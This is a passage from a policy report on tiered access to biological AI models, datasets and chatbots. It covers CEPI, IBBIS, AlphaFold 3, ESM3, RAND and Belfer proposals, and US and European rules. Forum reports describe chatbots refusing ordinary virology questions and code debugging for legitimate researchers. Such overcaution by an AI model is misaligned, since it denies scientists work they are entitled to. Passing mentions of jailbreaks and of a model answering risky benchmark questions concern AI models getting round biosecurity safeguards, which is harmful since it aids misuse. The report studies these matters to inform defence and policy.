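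The companies may also have an interest in the research itself. Anthropic now has its own biology laboratory, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). It could therefore judge applications from scientists whose work competes with its own, and applicants who explain their research purpose may reveal valuable plans. Using an outside reviewer, or strictly separating the laboratory from the staff who assess applications, would reduce this conflict of interest.

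However, some evidence points the other way. Anthropic probably gave up paying customers by keeping professional biology and drug development out of Fable 5. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so approved users pay no premium for the looser safeguards. OpenAI pays for the use of GPT-Rosalind in its biodefence programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces an initial 10,000 subscription places for research groups at academic and non-profit institutions, and *Made with Fable 5.1* describes these places as steeply discounted.

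Free and discounted access can attract future customers, so it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Such a motive wouldn't make the biological risk less real. The practical concern is that a small laboratory or a competitor may not get the same treatment as a major customer, and outsiders cannot check this without published criteria or refusal figures.

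## What funders, journals and makers of biological tools have adopted

Outside the chatbot companies, tiered access has spread unevenly. The vaccine funder CEPI has designed a tiered system but not yet built it, and the journal *Science* has accepted one for the materials behind a single paper. The makers of two well-known protein models, AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, released them with tiered access in 2024, but ESM3's successors are now almost entirely open.

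### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI wants the world to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a virus with pandemic potential. To help, it is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. In CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, its director of biosecurity compares the platform to ChatGPT. A scientist could use it to look for vaccine targets on a new virus, test hypotheses or plan a clinical trial. AI agents would carry out many of these tasks, using data and tools from organisations around the world.

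Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that access to each dataset or tool would depend on its dual-use risk, and users would have to pass stricter checks for riskier ones. The same system would protect material sensitive for other reasons, such as clinical data, companies' unpublished designs and data that countries share under international agreements. People who need the full range of data and tools would sign contracts with CEPI and its partners, and these could include biosecurity commitments.

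Using one system for all these purposes should save work, but a refusal might then have nothing to do with biosecurity. CEPI would need to tell applicants which concern applied, or a scientist might spend weeks proving good intentions when the obstacle was a drug company's licence.

AI agents make the tiers harder to enforce. An agent might combine several low-risk tools and produce a result that belongs in a higher tier, even if the user passed the required check for each tool. CEPI therefore plans further safeguards. Data would stay with the organisations that hold them, the models would have their own guardrails, and a separate AI agent might monitor the whole system and flag risks.

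### Who would count as a trusted user

CEPI is still working out who will decide which users to trust. Carter and Olsen want CEPI to set clear, objective criteria in advance, so that responsible users anywhere can get the access they need. These criteria would matter most in an outbreak, when many new users would apply at once.

On 3–4 March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi on AI for pandemic preparedness. Participants asked for decisions about trusted users and legitimate institutions to take account of context and respect equitable access. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted.

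Fixed criteria can conflict with attention to context. CEPI could reconcile the two by requiring every applicant to prove the same things but accepting different kinds of evidence. For example, every laboratory might have to show that someone oversees its work, but one without its own biosafety committee could name a national public health institute as its overseer.

Most of the work so far is preparation. CEPI (2026) has a template for identifying the risks of AI tools, and CEPI's *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* introduces its first biosecurity policy. RAND is helping CEPI identify ways people could misuse the Engine, and Sentinel Bio, a US philanthropy, is helping design the access rules. Carter and Olsen wrote after the Nairobi workshop that technical development was "just beginning". The tiers are not yet in use, so there are no approval figures.

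The design of CEPI's Engine closely follows NTI's managed access framework, but covers data as well as tools. Sarah Carter, the framework's lead author, advises CEPI on biosecurity. Carter and Butchello thank Sentinel Bio for funding their work. The Engine could become a valuable test of the framework, but CEPI's decision to use the framework is weak evidence that people who were not already involved find it persuasive.

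### Restricted files behind a *Science* paper

In a study published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere examined how well DNA synthesis companies' screening software handles AI-designed proteins. The team found deciding what to publish much harder than doing the original work. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within about two weeks. The team then spent 18 months to two years working out how to release the details responsibly.

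Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the information, while others said such information should never be shared. The team submitted a manuscript without the most sensitive details, and the journal's peer reviewers asked to see some of them. Microsoft then approached the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, about permanently controlling access to the sensitive material.

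Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, described three tiers of restricted material, in order of increasing concern:

1. The protein sequences that the team generated.
2. The same sequences, with a record of whether screening software caught them.
3. The software that the team used to generate and test them.

To decide what to restrict, the team asked whether publishing each item would make harm any easier than it already was. This allowed them to publish a lot of information they had left out of a December 2024 preprint.

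According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. IBBIS borrowed much of this process from the customer checks at DNA synthesis companies. Alexanian expects most applicants to qualify if they have a reason for wanting the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or can explain why they don't.

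IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they disagree, though the appeal goes to IBBIS itself. OpenAI's Trusted Access terms include no similar process.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the scheme permanently. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the risk declines, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. The scheme should therefore outlast platforms that depend on short-term grants, but few university laboratories could afford to endow an archive for each sensitive paper.

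Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The endorsement covered one paper, though Microsoft hopes others will copy the approach. Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other people who hold sensitive data. In its accounts of the scheme, Microsoft does not say how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has approved, so outsiders cannot tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian intended.

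The restrictions also offer only partial protection. The team built its software from open-source tools, so a skilled person might be able to repeat some of the work without asking IBBIS. They would still lack the finished software and the test results, which Alexanian considers the more helpful parts.

The scheme came three months before NTI's framework, which cites it as an existing approach of the same kind. It may also have influenced the framework, because it closely matches one of NTI's six case studies, which describes a small international organisation with a similar tool. Alexanian also co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper that recommended structured access, so some of the same people have worked on both proposed and adopted schemes.

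### Current terms for AlphaFold 3 and ESM3

EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, joined the research organisation Biohub in 2025. Biohub has since released two newer protein models, ESMC, which learns patterns from protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures. The current terms for these models and AlphaFold 3 are:

| Model and form | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
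| AlphaFold 3, website | Anyone doing non-commercial work | Fewer types of molecule than the full model |
| AlphaFold 3, weights | Researchers at non-commercial organisations, on application | No commercial use, and no copies from anyone except Google |
| ESM3-open, weights | Anyone | Developers left viral data out of the training |
| ESMC and ESMFold2, weights | Anyone | No restrictions on use in the licence |
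| Biohub's hosted platform | Anyone who registers for access | Filter for controlled pathogens and toxins, with exceptions on request |

Google's limits on AlphaFold 3 are mainly commercial. At first, the company offered the model only through a website, which it said balanced researchers' access with its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. Google widened access only after scientists protested.

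The terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) allow universities, non-profits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies to use the model. Boston University tells its researchers to enter the university's web address on the application form. Researchers must also say whether they will share the weights with colleagues, for example on a computing cluster. Successful applicants receive a download link by email, sometimes within hours.

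These rules sort users by whether they are commercial rather than by how risky they are. Even a drug company with excellent biosecurity cannot have the weights, and a university researcher with bad intentions meets the basic condition. The application still has some security value, since Google knows who received a copy and can turn people down. Carter and Butchello also note that commercial developers often consider misuse when deciding how to release a model.

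Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* apply similar commercial limits to a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect genes. They also exclude residents of embargoed countries and anyone barred by export controls or sanctions. Those exclusions follow from trade law and do not depend on how dangerous the model is.

### Why ESM3's limits changed

EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 in three sizes through an API and published the weights of one small version, ESM3-open. It limited the open version for both safety and commercial reasons. It left out viral data as a safety measure. The original licence, shown in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, prohibited commercial use and drug development. It also prohibited using ESM3-open to train a similar model, even for non-commercial purposes, which protected the company from competitors but did little for biosecurity.

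Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* now lists the MIT licence, so the earlier commercial limits no longer apply and companies can use and adapt the model too. The page showed 2,406 downloads over one month, which may overstate the number of users because one person can download a model several times.

Biohub released ESMC and ESMFold2 in May 2026. *A world model of protein biology* (Biohub, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. Scientists also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five therapeutic targets, and confirmed the results in the laboratory. A drug company that cannot get AlphaFold 3's weights can therefore download a comparable model from Biohub without applying. Google's restrictions may still protect its commercial interests, but they now do much less to prevent anyone from getting a model with similar abilities.

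Before Biohub released the models openly, its safety team compared them with existing open tools and tested whether they made specific misuse-related tasks easier. Hanke and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with those already public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, also co-wrote the research paper on Biohub's models.

A filter on Biohub's free hosted platform restricts keywords and sequences related to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers who need them for legitimate work can apply for "elevated access", and a review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits users from reconstructing sequences of concern or evading the safeguards, and allows Biohub to monitor use and suspend accounts.

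This is the reverse of NTI's approach, which never makes the hosted version harder to use than the weights. Anyone with a powerful enough computer, whether a virologist or someone with harmful plans, could avoid the 30-day wait by downloading ESMFold2. The filter therefore mainly restricts people who lack the equipment or skill to run the models themselves.

Carter and Butchello cite AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, which both came out before NTI's framework, as existing examples of tiered access. These examples show that developers can run such schemes and that scientists will use them. They are weaker evidence that developers will restrict a model for biosecurity reasons alone, because Google bases its tiers on commercial status and the commercial limits on ESM3-open no longer apply.

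### How other developers release their models

Most other developers have no access tiers. In Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models, about 58% had public code for running them, 46% had public training data and 23% had public weights. The lower figure for weights doesn't necessarily reflect caution, because others may be able to rebuild a model from its training code and data.

Openness also benefits science. About one in five models in the survey were built by training someone else's model further. Of these, 58 started from ESM-2, an earlier open model in the same family as ESM3. If its developers had offered it only through a basic API, many of those projects would have been harder or impossible. But openly releasing a popular base model could also pass any dangerous ability it has to dozens of others.

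Light checks on access to data seem compatible with wide use. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Developers still used it to train 38 of the models in the survey, more than any other source except three large public collections of protein and chemical data. The figure doesn't count scientists who gave up on registering, but it suggests that an account requirement like the one proposed for BDL-1 would not stop developers from building models.

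## Proposals for national rules and what governments have done

AI companies, funders and journals restrict access voluntarily and can change their terms at any time. Several research groups therefore want governments to set common rules, but as of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires tiered access to biological AI. Governments have acted mainly on synthetic DNA and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

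### RAND's layered defence

In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures aim to keep dangerous information from the wrong people, cut off the materials for a weapon, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers.

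RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that she wants large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with access tiers that reserve the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists. Drug and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data private. Guerra is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities and research institutes.

The strategy covers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). It could therefore support strict tiers for tools that help design a pandemic virus, but it is less useful for deciding how to treat tools that design toxins, which could kill people without starting a pandemic.

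The RAND team describes six types of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences research is close to America's. A lone person with little training depends on others for explanations, designs and DNA, so the attempt may end if a chatbot refuses to help and a DNA company rejects the order. A state can employ virologists, collect data and train its own models, so it loses much less when a foreign company denies it access.

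*Newly created viruses are a warning* lists other ways around the controls (Guerra, 2026). Some people can grow biological material without a commercial supplier, and some can design dangerous pathogens without AI. Even well-guarded models are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

States are easier to deter than to block. A government might abandon an attack if it expected investigators to trace the virus back to it, or if a fast response would contain the outbreak before it did much damage. RAND therefore counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

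A trained scientist with violent aims may pass an access check and care little about getting caught, so someone would also have to watch for suspicious behaviour. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs, because an odd chatbot conversation and an unusual DNA order may each look harmless alone. AI hosts would probably need legal protection to share such suspicions, like the protection US banks already have.

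RAND expects several of its proposed defences to weaken if the United States acts alone, and it expects the most difficult ones to take more than four years to build.

### The Belfer Center's plans for models, data and tools

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published their proposals in the same month. The proposals cover biological emergencies from prevention to recovery and treat access differently for general-purpose models, data and tools.

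One proposal would apply federal rules to general-purpose models above set thresholds of computing power and biological ability. Developers would have to test a model for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set standards for the tests. Developers that commission independent audits and adopt other safeguards could receive tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from liability. The requirements mainly concern testing and reporting, so a company could still decide which scientists to trust.

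The plan for data comes much closer to a national system of tiers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a 2019 count of more than 1,700 biological databases, with different kinds of data and different access rules. Existing controls also follow privacy more than the risk of misuse. Most large collections of human genetic data require approval, while the best-known collections of DNA sequences and protein structures are open to anyone. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend five main changes:

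- NIH would extend its access system for human genetic data to a broader class of data used to train AI.
- NIH, NIST and national security agencies would write common criteria for sorting datasets by dual-use risk, with common standards for access, audits and monitoring.
- Accredited academic, medical and public-interest researchers would get faster access through a standard credential.
- Congress would create a central office to set data standards and to store and manage access to biological data, including synthetic data generated by AI.
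- Congress would require developers of frontier models to disclose which categories of biological data they used in training.

Covering synthetic data would close a possible loophole. Someone with approved access to a restricted model could save thousands of its predictions and train a new model on them without the original measurements.

The plan does not yet define the tiers, but the Biosecurity Data Levels could supply definitions. The central office could do some of the work that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for a Pathogen Data Board. Relying on NIH would be quicker, since it already runs an access system, but would keep the conflict of interest that an independent board was meant to avoid.

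For biological tools, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss NTI's framework in detail and agree with its argument that developers lack the resources to run managed access. They suggest that the federal government could host tools behind a central API and work with researchers on independent monitoring, which would give small laboratories an alternative to publishing everything. However, an optional service would not stop anyone from releasing model weights, and scientists abroad might not want to send unpublished designs to a US government computer.

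### Licensed private auditors

The Belfer Center paper *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the US government define the safety outcomes that developers of frontier models must achieve and license private auditors to enforce them. NIST or CAISI would provide technical standards. After setting up the system at home, the United States would try to extend it abroad through treaties and shared standards.

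The paper criticises current safeguards as mostly voluntary, inconsistent between companies and vulnerable to commercial pressure. Private auditors could help because they can hire technical staff more easily than a government agency can. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor may attract customers by being lenient. The government would have to check the auditors' work and withdraw licences when necessary.

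Auditors could also examine how companies choose their vetted users. With access to the applications, they could compare decisions on similar ones, which outsiders cannot do now. The proposal focuses on safeguards built into models, so the government would need to add access decisions to the outcomes it defines.

The paper also recommends licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, which would control access to the machines but not to AI. Buyers would have to prove their identity and get approval before a purchase, and the government would register owners and track later transfers.

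### Evidence before licences

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the government a smaller part in deciding who can use which AI tools. Its policy options are meant for discussion and draw on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who did not necessarily endorse them. Developers could adopt risk-tiered access, with refusals, activity logs and checks for unusual behaviour. The government would measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biological tasks, strengthen DNA screening and clarify each agency's responsibilities.

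The emphasis on measurement comes from participants' repeated concern that research takes longer than AI development. One participant pointed out that studies influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. A rule based on such studies could permit abilities that newer models have made dangerous, or restrict tools over fears that better experiments would not support.

In a background paper for the meeting, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute discusses a licensing system, similar to controls on nuclear technology, for particularly risky biological AI tools. The government would introduce it only if dangerous capabilities clearly emerged. Chaudhry also asks whether the law should treat an AI that designs DNA as a munition, a software product or a public health matter. The classification would determine which agency regulates the AI.

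Waiting for clear evidence would spare scientists from rules they may not need, but it would be risky for tools with open weights, because many people could have copies by the time a test revealed a dangerous ability. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Such triggers would make a wait-and-see policy safer only if the tests kept up with the models and the government decided in advance what each result would mean.

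Other groups have looked for steps that could begin sooner. In January 2026, RAND and the US organisation Helena brought together 22 people from AI, biotechnology and biosecurity. Small teams designed safeguards, worked out how each might fail and drew up early plans with a role for each organisation involved, according to *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026). Planning for failure is useful for access schemes because a shared password can defeat them as easily as a clever attack can.

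A related paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), recommends filtering what users enter into biological tools and what the tools return. It also proposes rewards for people who find safety flaws, and better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment. Developers and agencies could start on much of this without a new law.

### What the US government has done

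The main federal and state measures differ in what they restrict, and none of them sets up tiers of users for biological AI:

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Effect on access to biological AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Revoked | Large AI models, with a lower reporting threshold for biological ones | None; it required reports but did not limit users |
| Export controls, January 2025 | Issued by the Commerce Department | Laboratory equipment that produces large biological datasets | Indirect; they make training data harder for some countries to produce |
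| California and New York laws | Passed | Frontier models in general | No tiers for biology users |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary framework | Frontier models in general | Early access for the government, not for scientists |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Frontier models in general | No tiers for biology users |
| DNA synthesis policy, November 2026 | Full effect in October 2027 | Synthetic DNA bought by federally funded researchers | None; it controls a material needed to build a design |

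Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast biology with nuclear technology, where US law classifies certain information as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. No comparable legal restrictions cover biological AI tools, automated laboratories or the data they generate.

The 2025 export controls restrict advanced instruments that measure cells and identify molecules. They are meant to stop rival countries from collecting data that could train powerful models, but they do little to stop a person inside the United States from downloading existing data.

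Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the state laws are the only mandatory AI safety obligations in the United States. They advise Congress not to override these laws unless it passes a federal standard that protects people at least as well through testing, transparency and incident reporting. Such requirements could reveal that a model helps with dangerous virology, but the developer would need another way to decide whether a particular virologist should still be able to use it.

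The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

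These cases show that the government can quickly restrict a model while a company still hosts it. But withdrawing a whole model also takes it away from people who use it for accounting or astronomy. Tiered access to biological AI would require decisions about particular abilities and users, and the framework provides no public procedure for making them.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before those standards exist. The auditors would not need a government licence, unlike those in the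 Belfer Center paper.

The government has more direct influence over data that it pays for. Its Genesis Mission could set access rules before anyone publishes the data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the Department of Energy to create controlled workspaces on the mission's computers for biological data. These would form the first part of a proposed National Institute for Bioresilience, a public-private organisation with secure facilities for sensitive functional data. Congress would have to establish and fund the full institute.

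### Bills in Congress

Most of the biosecurity bills that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list concern DNA synthesis, foreign biotechnology companies or preparation for pandemics. The AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, introduced in the 2023–24 Congress, came closer to addressing access. It would have required the government to assess safeguards such as data access controls and the way developers release models, but it would not have imposed any of them. The bill never reached a floor vote or a committee markup, where members amend a bill.

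In the current Congress, one Senate bill would require the health department to write a national strategy for public health threats from AI. Another, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make all DNA synthesis providers screen sequences and customers, even for orders that involve no federal money. Neither had reached markup when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues published their list in August. A House bill that would have NIST develop technical standards for DNA screening had reached markup but not a floor vote.

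DNA screening has attracted wider support than controls on AI. Guerra notes that the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026. Screening protects against dangerous designs from any source, including open models that no company controls. It is also easier for AI companies to support, because DNA suppliers would pay most of the direct cost.

That same month, members of both chambers introduced legislation to designate biological data as a strategic national resource. The designation could lead to stricter access, more public investment in data, or both, but it would not by itself determine which scientists could use a dataset.

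### Europe, Britain and international bodies

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the European Union's framework for regulating AI as the most comprehensive internationally. They count the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act, which was not yet law when they wrote, as part of that framework. The rules can apply to US companies that do business in Europe. The AI Act covers risk management, documentation, testing and incident reporting, but does not set up tiers of approved biologists. Melissa Hopkins found that its guidelines for general-purpose models appear to exclude a large protein model such as ESM3-large.

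The UK government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute. These tests can reveal dangerous biological abilities and lead a company to improve its safeguards. The institute does not license models or choose which scientists may use them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not set conditions for using dual-use software. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to promote common safety tests and incident reports through the OECD and G7, two groups of mainly wealthy countries. The United States has left the World Health Organization, which removes one forum for negotiating broader rules.

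International agreement would be particularly important for shared data. The Belfer Center paper describes a public collection of genetic sequences made up of three databases, in the United States, Japan and Europe. If only the US database required accounts for new viral sequences, researchers could use the other two, so all three would need to adopt the same policy. Even if one country restricted functional data, a foreign laboratory could publish similar measurements.

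### Slower science and foreign competitors

Supporters of access controls accept that these controls could slow useful research. Guerra writes that restricting some datasets could delay science that saves lives, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues acknowledge that regulation often brings compliance costs. Even when every legitimate application succeeds, scientists lose time waiting for approval. Lost research may also be harder to see than the benefits of controls, since nobody can count the experiments researchers decide not to attempt.

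A common credential could let biologists prove their identity once instead of applying separately to each database, and common standards could make scattered datasets easier to combine. These advantages depend on Congress or the agencies paying for the service as well as imposing the rules. Like other access checks, the credential would help established institutions most.

Opponents can also point to uncertainty about the danger. The Federation of American Scientists describes many of the most serious risks as speculative. Guerra stresses that it took elite scientists, well-equipped laboratories and hundreds of attempts to produce the AI-designed viruses that *Science* reported in August 2026, which infect bacteria. She adds that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. A government that restricted many tools on this evidence could impose definite burdens without being sure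 of the benefit.

The experiment is also evidence against relying entirely on individual developers. Scientific American notes that its safety measures, including filtering the model's training data, were largely voluntary. Another team could omit them, and nobody can recall data or weights after publication. These considerations favour early rules for a few unusually sensitive new datasets more than they favour broad restrictions on tools similar to those already available.

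Another objection is competition with China. The Belfer Center paper warns that excessive regulation could slow American medicine and AI while rivals ignore the same limits. Chaudhry likewise expects restrictions in one country to have limited effect if adversaries can get the same data or models elsewhere. This problem already exists with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3.1, from a Chinese company, answered almost all of BioTIER's risky questions. A strict US rule could inconvenience the country's vaccine researchers without stopping a domestic attacker who downloads a foreign model.

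This objection is strongest against rules for models, because anyone can copy open weights across a border. Controls on new data can serve both safety and competition, because they keep valuable measurements from foreign rivals while approved researchers at home can still use them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend federal review of foreign access to high-risk datasets and ask the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some training data. Their example of a country that treats such data as a national security asset is China, whose National GeneBank combines biological data with government-controlled synthesis and analysis.

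Rules designed for competition may miss the people most likely to misuse the data. A nationality test could exclude careful Chinese vaccine scientists and still admit malicious American ones. It could also make cooperation harder. Guerra argues that access controls will not work if they cover only half the globe, and wants to coordinate with China in particular. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend talks between officials and independent experts from both countries, starting with practical subjects such as DNA screening and laboratory safety. China would have less reason to adopt common access rules if the United States used them to exclude Chinese scientists, so negotiators would probably need to separate measures that protect against pandemics from those that protect a commercial lead.

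## One research request under every framework

A single invented request makes the frameworks easier to compare. Suppose a virologist at a US university wants to predict which variants of a circulating respiratory virus might escape current vaccines, so that manufacturers can update the vaccines in time. She works only on a computer and needs three things:

- recent measurements, made by another laboratory, of how well vaccinated people's antibodies recognise different variants
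- a biological AI tool that ranks variants by how likely they are to escape
- a chatbot's help with reading the literature, writing analysis code and interpreting the results

Most of the frameworks are still proposals. Suppose that governments and developers had put all of them into force as written, alongside the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic were running in early December 2026.

### The measurements

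The antibody measurements would fall under Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) 3 or 4 because they link variants of a human virus to immune evasion. At either level, the virologist would analyse them inside a trusted research environment. BDL-3 calls for "use approval" and BDL-4 for "pre-screening", but Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain how these differ.

The researcher would prove her identity, and she and her university would sign an agreement that ties her to a public-interest project. Bloomfield and colleagues say who would classify new data, but not who would approve a request to use it. The host of the research environment seems most likely to do that.

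They want applicants to get a fast answer and to be able to appeal to a neutral arbiter. No other framework offers both. However, they describe the appeal as a remedy against government decisions, so the virologist might not be able to appeal if a university ran the research environment, as Pannu would prefer.

She could avoid the process in two situations. If the measurements already existed when the rules took effect, the rules would not cover them. Governments would also lift the restrictions for a virus that was causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Her virus is already circulating, so it might qualify, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not define "significant". This leaves it unclear whether the exemption would cover viruses that return every winter, which are among those whose vaccines need regular updates.

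### The prediction tool

Under NTI's framework, the developer or platform would first have to choose a risk level for the tool. Carter and Butchello give two similar examples. Their level 3 model designs immune-evading variants of one harmless virus, and their level 4 model was trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data. A tool for one respiratory virus could fit either description. New measurements in its training data would suggest level 4, while a tool built only from public sequences might be level 3.

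At level 4, the virologist could use the tool through an API after a video call or a check of her identity document, plus evidence that she belongs to the scientific community. To download the full model, she would also need to document her project. At level 3, the checks for API use and for downloading would both be lighter. With publications and a grant, she should pass all of these checks. The developer or platform decides whether to grant access. Carter and Butchello want it to apply transparent criteria consistently, but they don't describe an appeal process.

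*Know Your Scientist* would send her to her own university first. The university would confirm her role and purpose and vouch for her, and the host of the tool would decide whether to trust the university. Her project closely resembles Feldman and colleagues' influenza vaccine example, so a reviewer who saw her flagged results should let her continue. The paper leaves the time limit for that review, and any appeal, to each host.

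The screening in this framework fits her tool badly, though. Feldman and colleagues wrote it for tools that generate new sequences, which software can compare with known pathogens. Her tool only scores the variants she enters, so its output contains little for the software to compare, and the host would have to screen her inputs as well.

She might also find a suitable tool that needs no permission, since several of the riskiest ones are already open source.

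### The chatbot's help

Marshall and colleagues would split her questions among BioTIER's three sets. Anyone could ask how respiratory viruses evolve or how vaccines work. As a verified researcher with institutional oversight, she could also get detailed help with some laboratory methods, such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. But the chatbot would refuse to provide detailed computer predictions of immune escape, whatever her credentials. Help with her analysis code is harder to classify, because the same code could count as routine data work or as part of an escape prediction.

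Marshall and colleagues do not say who would verify her or how she could challenge a refusal. They recommend rules for a chatbot's developer, so the developer would presumably decide both.

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme covers vaccine development and computational biology, so her project fits. She cannot apply as an individual, because the form requires someone with authority to act for the university. A university without an OpenAI account can still apply by entering "N/A" for its organisation number.

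Another option is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan. A paid subscription does not give access by itself, and API use needs its own approval.

OpenAI makes all these decisions. Its terms don't specify whether an approved vaccine laboratory can get detailed escape predictions, so the virologist would probably have to submit the request to the model to find out.

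To use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, she would apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic describes the model's current users as vetted organisations, but its page on the model doesn't give admission criteria or a way to appeal. If she used Anthropic's public model instead, a weaker model might answer her virology questions, as Anthropic arranged for Fable 5.

### The same request without an institution

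Now suppose the applicant is an equally skilled virologist in a low-income country who has published good work but has no employer. He wants to make the same predictions for his region's vaccination programme.

Feldman and colleagues give him the clearest answer: he needs a sponsor. The sponsor could be a university, a hospital's research centre, a government laboratory, a non-profit institute or a company. A national public health laboratory might be willing to sponsor him, but the host would also have to trust it, and a host abroad may know little about it.

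NTI's framework would suit him better. He could show that he belongs to a relevant scientific group instead of naming an employer, and use his publications as evidence that he is a scientist. That should be enough for API access, even at level 4. The full level 4 model would be much harder to get, because most of the suggested evidence comes from an institution. A personal research grant might satisfy the check, but without one he would need the developer to be flexible.

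It is unclear whether he would qualify for access under the Biosecurity Data Levels. Bloomfield and colleagues describe agreements with both researchers and institutions but do not explain how an independent scientist or an applicant from another country would qualify. Even if he did, he might have to pay to use the research environment.

BioTIER would give him only the answers open to everyone, since its middle set requires institutional oversight. But the chatbot would refuse to give detailed escape predictions to either him or the university virologist.

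OpenAI's Trusted Access is for organisations, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is for US universities. His best chance is probably Rosalind Biodefense, through which OpenAI supports trusted developers of biodefence and pandemic preparedness tools. He would still have to find a team that OpenAI would trust. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 does not say whether researchers abroad or without an organisation can qualify.

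Some real researchers describe similar trouble. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan reports that the chatbot refused virology questions from a personal account. The virologist's university had no institutional account through which to seek access. In another discussion, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user reports blocks on ordinary tasks such as debugging code and summarising results. That user thought Trusted Access was available only in the United States, or was hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's published terms do not limit it to the United States.

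Two forum posts cannot show how common these problems are. But the Taiwanese case suggests that having an employer is not enough if the employer has not joined the programme.

CEPI's planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine has the most inclusive aim, access for responsible users everywhere. But the independent researcher cannot tell whether he would qualify until CEPI publishes the criteria that Carter and Olsen call for.

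### The results side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the published text gives no answer.

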